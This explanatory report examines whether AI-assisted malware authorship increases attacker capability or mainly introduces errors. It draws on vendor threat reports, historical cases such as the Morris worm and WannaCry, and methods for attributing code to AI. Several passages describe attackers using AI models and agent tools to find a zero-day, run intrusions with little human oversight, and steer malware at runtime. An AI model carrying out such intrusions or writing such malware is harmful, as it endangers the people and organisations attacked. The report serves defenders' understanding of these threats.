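# AI-written malware: does it make attackers more capable or mainly add new mistakes?

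## What malware authors do and where AI comes in

Malware is software written to harm, spy on or extort the people whose computers it runs on. Attackers who wanted new malware used to have to write it, buy it or adapt someone else's. They can now also ask a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to write some or all of the code. This is called AI-assisted authorship. In its loosest form, vibe coding, a person describes the program to the model and barely reads the code it returns.

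Security researchers agree that attackers use AI to write malware, but disagree about whether it makes them more capable or mostly adds new mistakes. Both can be true, even of a single file. In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a periodic report by the company's threat analysts, described a criminal group's script that exploited a zero-day. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can use before users have a fix for it. The analysts had high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the script, and it was the first zero-day exploit they had attributed to AI in this way. Part of their evidence was a mistake in the script, which included a severity score for the flaw that the model had made up.

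So the main question is whether attackers achieve more with AI, after accounting for its errors, than the same attackers would have achieved without it. Researchers call that difference uplift. Showing that AI can write malware, or that AI-written malware contains mistakes, does little to answer that question.

### Writing the program is one stage of an attack

The usual way to describe an attack is with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October list 15 "tactics", or attacker goals, for attacks on organisations' networks, and 227 techniques for achieving them. Older descriptions give 14 tactics because MITRE split "defense evasion" into "stealth" and "defense impairment" in April 2026.

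For most purposes, an attack can be divided into four stages. First, the attacker gets in, perhaps by tricking an employee or logging in with a stolen password. Second, the attacker runs a program on the victim's machine. Third, the attacker makes sure the intrusion will survive a restart. Finally, the attacker steals data, locks it and demands money, or does both. Attackers also do a lot of exploring between these stages, a tactic called "discovery", which the security company CyberArk describes as trying to "figure out your environment". Writing malware is preparation for these four stages, and ATT&CK files it under "resource development".

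The AI-written part of an attack can be small, as it was in an intrusion from June 2026. *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (SC Media, 2026) reports the findings of the security firm Huntress. The attacker logged in remotely with stolen credentials, copied tools into a common Windows folder and ran a script that mapped the organisation's users, computers and groups, then compiled the results into spreadsheets and a report. The attacker took the data out with legitimate cloud tools. Huntress concluded that the script, whose title described it as "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", was vibe-coded. Without it, the attacker would still have been inside the network with a valid password. AI may have saved the attacker an hour of work or supplied a skill they lacked, but the public account doesn't establish which.

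Stolen logins are common, so this case is not unusual. Unit 42, the threat research and incident response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90% of its investigations. Its *Incident Response Report* (2026) describes attackers who increasingly "log in" with stolen credentials and tokens. Such attackers may not need better code.

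AI could also help attackers a great deal without writing any malware. Google's May report ends with a table that matches the uses of AI its analysts saw to ATT&CK techniques. Of its thirteen entries, one is developing malware and two more concern disguising it. The rest include researching a victim's staff and suppliers, writing phishing messages, and finding or building exploits. Looking only at malware would therefore miss most of the kinds of use in the table. The table doesn't record how often each occurs, so it can't show where attackers benefit most.

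Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) argues that creating a sample and deploying it against a defended network are different problems, and that malware authors have not yet managed to use AI to solve the second. The Huntress case fits this claim well enough. However, the customer data behind the claim stops in June 2025, more than a year before the report's publication date, and the field changes quickly.

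The type of attacker matters as well as the stage of the attack. Atlantic Council's *Hacking with AI* (2024), an early study from a think tank with no security product to sell, analyzed the question by both. This seems right, because a novice who cannot program and a state agency with a staff of developers need help with different parts of the work, and an error that ruins the novice's attack may delay the agency by only an afternoon.

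### Staying hidden

Attackers also have to avoid getting caught. Operational security (OPSEC) is the practice of hiding their identity, tools and plans. OPSEC failures usually take the form of artefacts, which are traces left in code or on a server, such as comments, file paths or logs.

Several researchers think AI wrote part of FunkSec, for example, which is ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment). Unit 42 found file paths inside the finished programs that revealed project names, including "Funksec" and "Darkzone". Its analysts inferred from those paths, the shared code and the build dates that a developer was reworking one program under several working names. They counted seven versions in six days of January 2025 and took that pace as a sign of AI assistance.

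Malware authors can leave traces such as file paths without using AI, but AI tools add another place where traces can collect. An attacker who uses an AI coding tool may create a session log, the stored record of a user's exchanges with the tool. If the model runs on a company's servers, that company may also see the requests. Google's analysts, for example, list Gemini, the company's own model, among the sources of their findings.

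### Four roles for AI

"AI malware" is a loose label. The collection that Unit 42 studied included cryptocurrency miners whose only connection with AI was the word "ChatGPT" in the filename. Among cases where AI does some work, four roles are worth keeping apart:

1. AI helps a programmer. APT27, a hacking group that Google links to China, used Gemini to speed up work on an application for managing a fleet of devices, probably ones that relay traffic to hide where it comes from.
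2. AI writes most of the program, as with the network-mapping script that Huntress recovered.
3. The program calls an AI model while it runs. PROMPTSPY, a backdoor for Android phones, sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and acts on the reply, according to Google.
4. AI acts as an agent that carries out the intrusion. Google analysed a suspected China-linked attacker who turned two agent tools, Hexstrike and Strix, on a Japanese technology firm, where the tools could search for weaknesses and verify them with little human oversight.

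*AI Malware*, a post by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, uses a different classification with five types. One is malware that carries its own model and runs it on the victim's machine. Recorded Future knew of no confirmed public example, though the newest cases it discusses are from late 2025.

The line between the first role and the second is blurry. Investigators can rarely tell from a finished program how much of it a person typed, and an experienced developer who uses AI for a tenth of the code may leave the same telltale comment as a beginner who uses it for everything. Still, these two roles are the most useful for studying mistakes, because the model finishes its work before the program reaches a victim, and investigators can then read the code for errors and traces.

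Malware that calls a model while it runs raises other issues, such as its dependence on a service that someone else can switch off. Agents are directly relevant to whether AI makes attackers more capable, because they carry out parts of the attack that a person would otherwise have to do. They can also expose the person using them, because the tools may keep a record of what they did and who asked for it.

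### Two positions

*Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports comments by Selena Larson, principal threat researcher at the security company Proofpoint, at a conference in Dublin on 11 November 2026. Larson said AI had in many cases made attacks less effective, and pointed to errors in malware, phishing campaigns and exploits. She called the idea that AI automatically gives attackers the abilities of the best developers "marketing nonsense".

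The position is narrower than that phrase suggests. Larson accepts that AI has increased the speed and scale of campaigns, and that attackers now exploit known weaknesses faster and more easily. She calls AI a productivity tool that is "only as good as its operator". She disputes the inference that more attacks mean more sophisticated ones.

In May 2026, by contrast, Google said attackers were moving from early experiments to the "industrial-scale application of generative models". Its most striking example was the zero-day. Google also reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google judged that the resulting arsenal would be impractical to manage without AI. If so, AI lets the group do something it otherwise couldn't, which is more than an ordinary productivity gain.

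But "industrial-scale" mostly describes how much AI attackers use and how they organise their access to it, not how often they succeed. In the same report, Google says attackers most commonly use language models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting, and calls the use of AI to disguise malware "often experimental". Three months earlier, in February 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* had reported "productivity gains" in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development, a claim Larson could have accepted without qualification.

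Google's view has since moved further from Larson's. In September, Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, covered a report on criminals and states that use AI to automate and scale their attacks. On 16 November 2026, five days after the Dublin talk, Google published a *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* titled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. The May wording is therefore a midpoint in Google's changing view, and six months separate it from Larson's talk, which matters when comparing the two.

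Some of the disagreement probably arises because Larson and Google see different evidence. Larson's examples are attacks that got far enough for a defender to examine them, and at that stage a broken program or an empty email is obvious. Google can also watch attackers use its own model, before anyone knows whether their work will succeed. Even if both were looking at the same attackers, Larson would probably see more failures and Google more ambition.

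Unit 42 takes a middle position, though its staff don't quite agree. Its *AI, Automation and Attacks* concludes that AI is changing the speed and scale of attacks more than the attacks themselves. Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat intelligence, has seen no meaningful shift in capability and thinks the media make the campaigns look bigger than they are. His colleague Richard Emerson puts more emphasis on how sophisticated and scalable the use of AI has become, and cites a case in which an AI agent that was not fully autonomous carried out an extortion operation from start to finish.

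### Who reports the cases

Almost all the public evidence comes from organisations with a stake in the answer.

Security vendors supply most of the evidence on AI-written malware, since their products run on the machines that attackers target. They may exaggerate the threat, because fear sells security software. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which came out on the same day as the November threat report, warns about autonomous attacks and promotes Google's AI defence product. Recorded Future, itself a vendor, counts four "first-ever" announcements about AI malware or AI attacks between July and November 2025 and finds that vendors are quick to claim more than anyone can independently verify.

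Yet vendors also have a reason to play the threat down. A company can reassure customers by saying its existing products already stop AI-written malware, and Unit 42 reports that Palo Alto Networks products blocked every sample that tried to reach one. Larson's message that defence stays the same similarly suits an established vendor. But *AI Cyber-Attacks*, an undated marketing page from her employer, Proofpoint, says that AI makes traditional attacks "devastatingly more effective". Because vendors can gain from either message, a reader can't correct for their interest by assuming the threat is always smaller than they say. Larson's talk goes against her own company's advertising, which makes it somewhat more credible.

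Only AI companies see the requests that attackers send to their models. Reporting misuse shows that a company is watching and advertises how powerful its model is, but no company wants its product to be behind a serious attack. When Anthropic, the maker of Claude, described what it called the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign, critics objected that people had still stepped in at some decision points, and Recorded Future lists the case as "highly contested". Outsiders seldom have the logs that would settle such disputes. Google is both a security vendor and an AI company, so it has the motives of both. It also has the unusual advantage of being able to see both requests to its models and malware used in attacks, whereas most AI companies see only the requests and most security vendors have to guess what wrote a program.

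Police and government agencies have less to sell. They care about convictions, deterrence and, where a foreign state is involved, diplomacy. Police tend to publish late and only what a case requires, and they learn most about the people they catch, which must skew the record towards careless attackers. Government teams are sometimes the first to find new malware. Ukraine's computer emergency team discovered LAMEHUG, a program that gets commands from an AI model as it runs, and Recorded Future says it is attributed to the Russian group APT28 with moderate confidence.

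Academics gain from striking demonstrations, and these can be mistakenly recorded as real attacks. In 2025 the security company ESET publicised PromptLock, which became known as the first AI-powered ransomware. It was a research prototype, not the work of criminals. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) identifies it as "Ransomware 3.0".

Unlike case reports, laboratory studies can compare AI-generated malware directly with real samples. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) paired real malware samples with plain-language descriptions and compared the code language models wrote with the originals. The generated code often looked quite different from the real sample but still behaved as intended. This is good evidence of what models can write, but it reveals little about how attackers use the output. On that question, the paper's introduction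 relies on reports from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Academic papers that cite the same few company reports don't independently confirm them.

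## Mistakes human malware authors made without AI

Attackers made plenty of mistakes before AI models could write code for them. To judge whether AI adds new ones, we need to know what kinds of mistakes attackers made without it and how often. Published cases give a good picture of the kinds, but their frequency is much less clear.

### What counts as a mistake

A mistake here means something an attacker does or builds into a program that unintentionally works against the attacker's own aims. Those aims have to be the standard because the usual standards for software don't fit malware. A program that has no documentation and crashes after an hour would embarrass an ordinary developer, but those flaws may not matter to an attacker whose program needs only a minute to steal a file.

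Mistakes in this sense come in three kinds:

- A code defect stops the program from doing what its author meant it to do.
- An OPSEC failure exposes something the attacker meant to hide.
- Noisy conduct draws a defender's attention while the attack is still going on, for example by slowing the victim's computers to a crawl.

One event can count as more than one kind of mistake, but the kinds tend to hurt the attacker at different times. A defect can ruin an attack on the day it happens, whereas an OPSEC failure may not matter until an investigator connects it to something else years later.

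This definition is hard to apply because attackers rarely explain their aims. Porcella, Wadhams and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Characterizing and Codifying Malware Sophistication*, when they tried to adapt an international quality standard for ordinary software to malware. They kept four of the standard's nine characteristics: reliability, security, maintainability and flexibility. They dropped "functional suitability", which is whether a program does what it is supposed to do. They concluded that nobody can assess this for malware without the source code or a specification. In practice, an investigator usually has to guess the aim from the program and then judge the program by that guess, which is a bit circular.

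Malware authors also sometimes add useless code on purpose to hinder analysis, so junk in a program may not be a mistake. Porcella and colleagues describe a "deceptive simplicity paradox", in which an advanced program looks crude because its author designed it to defeat the analyst's tools.

### The Morris worm: a deliberate feature that went wrong

The Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, is a good test of the definition because a court described what its author wanted. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released it onto the early internet in 1988. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, says he wanted to show that network security was weak. He meant the worm to spread widely without drawing attention and to use little computing time. Instead it copied itself so often that machines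 around the country crashed or froze.

The runaway copying came from a deliberate choice. Morris knew that several copies on one machine would slow it down and expose the worm, so the program checked whether a machine already had a copy. But he worried that other programmers would block the worm by making their machines falsely answer "yes", so he had it copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer. He underestimated how often machines would be checked, and he expected routine shutdowns every week or two to clear out the extra copies. However, each new copy also searched for machines to infect, which led to more checks and still more copies.

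The one-in-seven rule did what Morris wrote it to do, and he had a reason for it. But he got the estimate behind it wrong, which made the worm noisy on a national scale. The definition of a mistake works for this case only because his aim is on record.

In *The Internet Worm Program*, Spafford (1988), a computer scientist at Purdue University, analysed reconstructed versions of the worm's code within weeks of its release. He reasoned that the worm's author either didn't understand how it would spread or didn't care. He thought the first was more likely because the program included mechanisms to limit its own growth. The court's later account agrees with his.

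The definition fails for a second oddity in the same program, because nobody can say whether it was a mistake without knowing the author's aim. The worm occasionally tried to send a single byte to a computer at the University of California, Berkeley, but the code was wrong and nothing ever arrived. Spafford suggested that the author might have planned to track the worm from there, in which case the broken code was a defect, or might have wanted to cast suspicion on people at Berkeley. A failed attempt to send something could cast suspicion just as well as a successful one, so the code may have served that purpose even though it was broken.

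Most of the worm's other errors were more ordinary. Parts of the program supplied the wrong number of inputs to other parts, used values before setting them, or never ran. Spafford called the quality of the code "mediocre" and attributed the errors to carelessness, inexperience or haste. One section was far better than the rest. It checked passwords nine times faster than the standard software, and Spafford suspected that somebody else had written it. Since the worm had both dead code and sudden jumps in quality in 1988, these features are not enough by themselves to show that an AI model wrote part of a program.

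Some of the errors reduced the harm. One kept the worm from infecting certain machines it had already found. The overload also revealed the worm, and researchers at Berkeley published interim measures against it within twelve hours of its discovery. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 1989 that most sites had removed the worm by Friday evening, two days after its release.

The worm did a lot of damage despite its many faults. It destroyed no files, according to the GAO, but it used up sites' computing time and staff time. Nobody knows how many machines it infected. Press reports gave a figure of about 6,000, which reportedly came from applying one university's guess at its own infection rate, 10%, to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users estimated that the worm infected between 1,000 and 3,000 machines and caused losses of between $100,000 and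 $10 million. The loss estimate is very imprecise, but two large government research centres alone reported losses of $72,500 and $100,000.

When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. Because of his miscalculation, the worm had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late to help. He had released the worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to disguise its origin at Cornell, but a jury still convicted him. The trial court sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

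### Defects that gave defenders a way in

WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread in 2017, had a much simpler weakness. It checked a particular internet domain before running. When someone registered that domain, the outbreak stopped, as Help Net Security's *Malware ships with bugs that defenders could use against it* recounts. *Exploring the connection between coding habits and cognitive styles in malware developers* (Vouvoutsis, Patsakis and Casino, 2026) calls the check a "hard-coded kill switch".

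That name suggests that the authors wanted an off switch, which is only one possible explanation. Whatever the check was for, they presumably didn't want a stranger to end their extortion campaign with it. WannaCry is therefore easier to classify than the broken message to Berkeley, even without a court ruling on the authors' intent.

Other ransomware has failed at its essential task of keeping the key to the victim's files out of reach. If the program generates its keys badly, an analyst may be able to work them out. Help Net Security notes that reverse engineers, who reconstruct how a finished program works, have used such errors to build free recovery tools. This is a clear defect because it removes the victim's main reason to pay. But a recovery tool can't undo the days a hospital or business spent without its files, and it doesn't help anyone who paid before the tool existed.

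Police and researchers also took over Emotet and Torpig, two botnets (networks of infected machines under one controller), by exploiting flaws in how they operated. Such a takeover is a major loss for a criminal, but the criminal must first have a working botnet.

In all these cases, the malware reached victims before anyone found the flaw. So a serious defect can cut an attack short without preventing it, and carelessness in the code is a poor guide to how much harm it will do.

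The market for criminal software provides similar evidence. Vouvoutsis and colleagues describe an earlier study of 30 exploit kits, which are packages of attack tools that criminals sell to one another. The kits had low internal security standards and many known kinds of weakness, but they sold well, so their buyers evidently cared about other things. Common off-the-shelf malware can also work well without being sophisticated, if sophistication means the specialised knowledge and effort that go into a program, as Porcella and colleagues define it.

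### A suspected state operator's files

A large leak from 2025 suggests that people working for states can be careless too, though they might be expected to take more care than a graduate student writing a worm or mass-market criminals.

In *APT Down*, an article in the hacking magazine *Phrack*, the hackers Saber and cyb0rg (2025) presented files from one operator's workstation and his rented phishing server. They believed the operator belonged to Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group, and called him "KIM". They don't explain how anyone obtained the files, so the theft itself can't count as evidence that he was careless.

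The files included an ordinary document where the operator kept working passwords for his email and servers. His browser history, about 20,000 entries long, showed which sites he visited and which tools he downloaded. His email address was visible in the public records of a domain he had registered for phishing. He also kept strict office hours, connecting at around 9 a.m. and leaving by 5 p.m. Pyongyang time. These are all OPSEC failures, and none of them, as Saber and cyb0rg describe them, involved an AI tool. AI session logs can now expose an operator in the same way that documents and browser history exposed this one.

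The control page for his phishing site also had a defect that let outsiders bypass the password and read the results. In 2023 he tried to buy a domain, and the registrar disabled it within days. When he asked for it back, the registrar told him to prove that he could act for Microsoft or confirm that the domain was unrelated to the company. This was a minor case of noisy conduct, since the purchase drew attention before he could make much use of the domain.

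He was still dangerous despite these mistakes. According to Saber and cyb0rg, he had thousands of the certificate files that South Korean officials use to sign documents and prove their identity. He also had source code from the foreign ministry's email system and, apparently, access to an internal government network. His logs recorded phishing against South Korea's military counterintelligence agency as recently as three days before.

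*Inside the Kimsuky Leak* (2025), by DomainTools, a company that tracks internet domains, adds that the logs include successful logins as "super administrator". The company also describes a rootkit, a tool for hiding deep inside an operating system, and concludes that the operator wanted long-term access. An amateur would be unlikely to assemble all this, though the tools don't prove that the operator himself was a gifted programmer. The instructions for one tool told the user to get in touch if it failed, which Saber and cyb0rg took as a possible sign that state groups were sharing code and support.

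The leak also revealed far more about his activities than his identity. His computer had Korean settings, and some of his domains matched earlier Kimsuky operations. But he translated Korean into simplified Chinese, and he took time off for the Dragon Boat Festival, a public holiday in China but a normal working day in North Korea. Saber and cyb0rg "cautiously" concluded that he was Chinese and served the interests of both countries. DomainTools leaned towards a North Korean who might be working from China. *Larva-25010*, an analysis by the South Korean security company AhnLab, uses a separate label for the operator and reports the link to Kimsuky as the leakers' claim.

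Even the office hours are weaker evidence than they seem, because Seoul and Pyongyang share a time zone, and anyone who sends fake emails to South Korean officials has an obvious reason to work during those officials' working hours.

Saber and cyb0rg also raise the possibility of a false flag, an operation designed to look like someone else's. The operator may have pointed some of his domains at internet addresses that researchers already associated with Kimsuky. If so, one of his apparent mistakes was a deception that worked as he intended. The byte sent to Berkeley poses the same difficulty, but more is at stake here because governments may act on who they think is responsible.

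The operator who left passwords in a document may have belonged to a well-resourced group, so a sloppy mistake isn't enough to conclude that an attacker is a beginner or relied on AI. His case alone doesn't show how careful state groups are in general.

### How common such mistakes were

The largest available count of malware authors' mistakes covers only those in their code. Vouvoutsis and colleagues ran four automated scanners over the leaked source code of 658 malware projects and found at least one recognised type of software weakness in 591 of them (89.8%). Most projects had only a few types of weakness, but several had more than 60.

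The scanners apply the rules of ordinary software and don't account for the attacker's aims, so their results don't show that nine in ten malware projects contain a mistake. Many of the flags concern untidiness that an author could safely ignore, such as values that the program stores but never uses. Others concern weak checks on user input, which Vouvoutsis and colleagues say can hardly affect whether the malware infects a machine or stays there.

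Some flagged weaknesses may be deliberate. Some malware doesn't check that it is connected to the right server, which lets defenders intercept its traffic and locate infected machines. But Vouvoutsis and colleagues point out that malware authors may skip this check on purpose, because a proper certificate could help investigators trace them. An attacker who knowingly accepts one risk to avoid another hasn't made a mistake by the definition used here, although they may have misjudged which risk was greater.

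The researchers give no figure for ordinary software to compare with the 89.8%. They also scanned 249 harmless open-source projects, but left out the matching share because they expected most of the findings there to be false alarms. That is reasonable, but the same scanners presumably raise false alarms on malware too. The researchers instead compared the types of weakness in each group. Malware had a larger share of mismatched inputs and missing integrity checks, while harmless software had a larger share of dead code and of tests that always give the same answer, so not every kind of sloppiness is typical of malware.

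The weaknesses are also not independent of one another. More than two-fifths came from code that appears in several malware families. If one author makes an error and five others copy it, perhaps without noticing, a scanner counts six weaknesses from one original mistake.

The study's findings on effort need similar care. Vouvoutsis and colleagues report that malware which took more work to write had somewhat fewer weaknesses, and they put the median effort at 0.40 person-months. They didn't observe anyone working, however. They used a standard formula:

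effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.05

The median program had about 183 lines, and putting 0.183 into the formula gives 0.40. "Effort" is therefore just another measure of length, and the finding is that longer programs had slightly fewer flags. It can't show that more careful authors made fewer errors.

The malware looked much like normal software, which may be the more useful result. It scored about as well as the harmless projects on a common measure of maintainability, and structure alone couldn't reliably separate the two groups. This is partly because the malware programs were short and did little. Some of the same people may also write both kinds of software. The criminal group FIN7, for example, used a fake company to try to recruit legitimate developers. The comparison is rough because the malware was mostly written in C and C++, and the harmless projects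 mostly in Python and JavaScript. Still, the typical human malware author is probably something like a lone hobby programmer, and that is the baseline for judging AI-written malware.

Other collections of flawed malware are even less suited to estimating how often malware has flaws. SC Media's *Can understanding flaws in malware help defenders prevent attacks* reports that the security company Zscaler examined malicious programs from late 2019 to March 2021, but it chose programs that had crashed in its test system, so the sample can't show how common bugs are in malware generally. Zscaler also had to ask whether the apparent bugs were real errors or "escape mechanisms", according to Security Magazine's *Bugs in malware creating backdoors for security researchers*. *PEVuln*, by Ross, Olukoya and colleagues, presents a dataset built around Malvuln, a catalogue of malware with known security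 flaws. The dataset should help to train tools that find such flaws, but it can't show what share of all malware has them.

None of these collections provides a base rate, meaning the share of all malware, or of all attacks, in which the attacker made a given kind of mistake. The leaked projects are an unusual sample, and a tiny one given that Porcella and colleagues cite a count of more than 450,000 new malicious programs a day in 2024. The collections also don't measure OPSEC failures or noisy conduct.

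Well-known cases can't fill the gap because they are a biased sample. Like police cases, they over-represent careless attackers, but they also tend to leave out programs too broken to run, which makes attackers' code look better than it is. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

An error rate for AI-written malware doesn't by itself show whether AI makes malware better or worse. If investigators found errors in ninety of a hundred AI-written programs, that wouldn't show that AI makes malware worse, because scanners flagged almost the same proportion of the leaked projects. Those projects may also include code that AI helped to write, which Vouvoutsis and colleagues don't separate out. If investigators found errors in only fifty, that wouldn't show that AI makes malware better unless they had counted errors the same way as Vouvoutsis and colleagues and looked at similar programs.

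Selena Larson's claim that AI has in many cases made attacks less effective depends on a comparison with attacks made without AI. She may well be right, since her company sees a great many attacks. But a list of AI errors can't establish her claim without a matching record of the mistakes similar attackers made without AI, including in attempts that failed before anyone noticed them.

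## How AI-written malware is recognised and counted

Comparing AI's mistakes with human ones requires knowing which programs AI wrote, and this is often hard even for specialists. Zorz (2026), in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, interviewed Lindsay Kaye, vice president of threat intelligence at the security company HUMAN Security. Kaye has taken malware apart for much of her career. She said that in her current job she had never analysed malware written fully by AI, "at least to my knowledge", though she may have done so without noticing.

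The four main kinds of evidence for AI authorship, from weakest to strongest, are the style of the code, files left over from its development, the AI company's own records, and a suspect's seized devices or confession. This order is rough, since a very specific trace in the code can be stronger evidence than a boastful confession.

### From code style to confessions

Kaye usually suspects that AI wrote a script because it has comments that describe every function in the same format, uniform log messages with good grammar, or emojis. Huntress had similar reasons for calling the network-mapping script AI-written. SC Media reports that the script contained a placeholder where a server's name should have been, several fallback methods for the same job and far too much coloured text.

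People can produce all of these too. Professional developers are supposed to describe their functions, although Kaye says malware authors don't normally bother. Placeholder names also appear in example code on the internet, which malware authors were copying long before language models. A nervous programmer may add fallbacks. Analysts can also judge the style of a script much better than that of a compiled program, because comments disappear when a developer compiles a program into the form that a computer runs.

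Style is more convincing evidence of AI use when analysts can compare it with something else the author wrote. FunkSec, a ransomware group that appeared in late 2024, published tools with detailed comments in perfect English. Its members wrote very basic English elsewhere, and Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) concluded that a language model had probably written the comments. That is a good explanation, but the group could also have copied code or had help from someone with better English. The security company Kaspersky separately examined the ransomware and found generic placeholder comments and incompatible commands for different operating systems, but someone who pasted together code from several sources might leave the same traces.

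Some traces are much more specific. Arctic Wolf Labs, a security company's research team, found malicious code containing the kind of citation markers that the Chinese AI model DeepSeek adds to its answers when it searches the web. Hardly anyone would type these markers by hand, so they are close to proof that the file contains AI output. They don't show how much of the remaining code came from the model, or whether the attacker prompted the model directly or copied an answer someone else had posted.

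Leftover development files, such as plans, test results or instructions to a coding tool, can show how a program was made. Analysts rarely see these files because they normally stay on the developer's machines. Even when analysts find them, the files may not prove that the developer used AI, because a human team could also write and follow a detailed plan, and an attacker could plant files to mislead investigators. Files that an AI tool creates automatically are stronger evidence of AI use.

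An AI company can see the requests sent to its models, so it can tell that an attacker used them without relying on code style. Google's analysts, for instance, could see that APT27 had used Gemini, but they had to infer the purpose of the group's device-management application from details such as the types of device it supported. Security Boulevard's *VoidLink Represents the Future of AI-Developed Malware* (2026) repeats Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign the company reported. That figure depends on how one divides the campaign into units of work.

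A request in an AI company's records shows that someone used its model. But most AI companies see only the requests made to their own models, so if an attacker uses two companies' products, each company sees only some of the attacker's requests.

Investigators who seize a suspect's computer may be able to link the request to a model, the code it returned, and the program that ran on the victim's machine. International Business Times UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026) describes such a case in Japan. A teenager allegedly used ChatGPT to develop software for an attack that disrupted Bandai Namco Filmworks' services and deleted more than 46,000 accounts. The suspect's saved exchanges with ChatGPT would be strong evidence of AI authorship if they matched the software used in the attack, but the allegation alone is not.

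A confession without such files is weaker evidence, because criminals may lie about AI to look more advanced than they are or to blame the tool. FunkSec's developer told Check Point that they had used generative AI, according to Raconteur. The group had something to gain from the claim, because it wanted attention and promoted its own AI chatbot for criminals. But the developer's account was fairly modest. They described themselves as "a developer and not a coder", which Sergey Shykevich, who leads threat intelligence at Check Point, took to mean that they relied on a mixture of AI and other people.

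The admission, the comments and Kaspersky's findings make FunkSec one of the better-supported cases of AI-assisted authorship, but they don't show how much of the ransomware AI wrote. The "other people" might account for some of the good English.

### Google's zero-day

In one prominent case, a zero-day exploit that Google reported in May 2026 was judged to be AI-written because of its code style. The script let someone with a valid password get past the second login check in a popular tool for managing computer systems. Several criminal groups were planning to use it against many targets at once. Google alerted the tool's maker and believes it may have stopped the attack before it began.

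Google did not think the attackers had used Gemini, so its analysts presumably had no prompts to examine. Their confidence that the attackers had used some AI model was based on the script, which had an invented severity score, detailed help menus, a tidy textbook layout and a great many explanatory comments like those in a programming tutorial.

The score is the strongest of these clues. Security researchers rate flaws on a standard scale, but a flaw that was still secret would normally have no published rating, so whoever or whatever wrote the script must have made one up. A criminal has little reason to rate the severity of their own exploit. A language model has learned from many published descriptions of flaws, most of which include a score, so it may well add one where nobody needs it. However, a person could also have included a score by starting from a template for reporting flaws,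 and a careful programmer could have produced the notes, menus and layout. Together, these features make AI authorship quite likely, but Google doesn't say how often its analysts' high-confidence judgements of this kind are wrong.

Google also claimed that AI helped to find the flaw. The script's style isn't evidence for this, because an attacker who found the flaw by hand, or bought it, could have asked a model to write the script afterwards, and it would have looked the same.

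Google based its second claim, that AI found the flaw, on the type of flaw. The tool's developers had built in an exception that contradicted their own login check. Google's analysts say that conventional scanning software is poor at noticing such contradictions and that the best language models are good at it. AI could plausibly have found the flaw, but human researchers also find contradictions by reading code, so the evidence for this claim is considerably weaker than the evidence that AI wrote the script. Yet AI finding an unknown flaw would tell us more about how much it helps attackers, because that is usually the harder task.

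### VoidLink

Analysts studied VoidLink without realising that AI had largely written it. VoidLink is a toolkit for keeping long-term, hidden access to Linux computers, particularly those that run cloud services. Check Point found the first samples in December 2025 and published its analysis on 13 January 2026. At that point, it had seen no infections of real victims.

Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026) called the toolkit "far more advanced than typical Linux malware". It had 37 plug-in modules and a web dashboard for running attacks. The analysts did not mention AI and described the "developers", in the plural, as highly skilled and proficient in several programming languages. They thought the toolkit might be a commercial product, partly because its documentation was so thorough.

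Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), published a week later, gave a very different account. The developer had left a server folder open to the public. It contained source code, planning documents and files that TRAE, a programming tool with an AI assistant, creates automatically. The TRAE files preserved parts of the developer's instructions to the assistant. The thorough documentation now looked like the work of a language model.

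Check Point watched the malware grow much faster than its planning documents projected. The documents had at first seemed to support the original theory, because they divided the work among three teams. The earliest, dated 27 November 2025, set out a 20-week schedule, and later material described more than 30 weeks of work. But a test record dated 4 December, a week after the date on the first plan, showed a working program with more than 88,000 lines of code. By then someone had also submitted a compiled version to VirusTotal, a public service for scanning suspicious files. The date of that submission doesn't depend on the developer's clock.

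The analysts then compared the source code with the coding rules in the plan and found such a close match that they had little doubt the developer had used those rules. They also gave the planning documents to a model in the same programming tool and told it to build the toolkit step by step. The model began to produce code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content.

That experiment shows that a model could have written VoidLink from those documents, but human programmers who followed such detailed rules might also have written similar code. For the same reason, the code's close match with the rules doesn't settle whether a model wrote it. The assistant's files and the speed of the work are better evidence.

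The instructions referred to existing code, so the developer didn't start from nothing, which could partly explain the speed. Check Point thinks this code was minimal and that the model rewrote all of it, but its analysts didn't have the full conversation with the assistant, so they couldn't measure the model's share directly. Still, it is hard to think of a likelier explanation than AI authorship for the assistant's files, the imaginary teams and the dates together.

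Check Point's later summary is less careful. In January, its analysts wrote that a single person was "likely" responsible. By March, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) stated this as fact and added that the developer had finished a 30-week engineering effort in under a week. But the 30 weeks came from the AI-generated plan, and nobody had estimated how long a human team would need. The toolkit wasn't finished in a week either, since the report of 13 January described most components as "close to completion". The dates do suggest that the developer had a working early version after about a week, which is still impressive.

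Check Point concluded that analysts should assume AI involvement by default, even when they see no sign of it. This is reasonable advice for investigating a new program because it reminds analysts to check for AI involvement, but it doesn't help them count AI-written malware because the assumption also covers programs that AI didn't write.

### Arctic Wolf's 22,331 files

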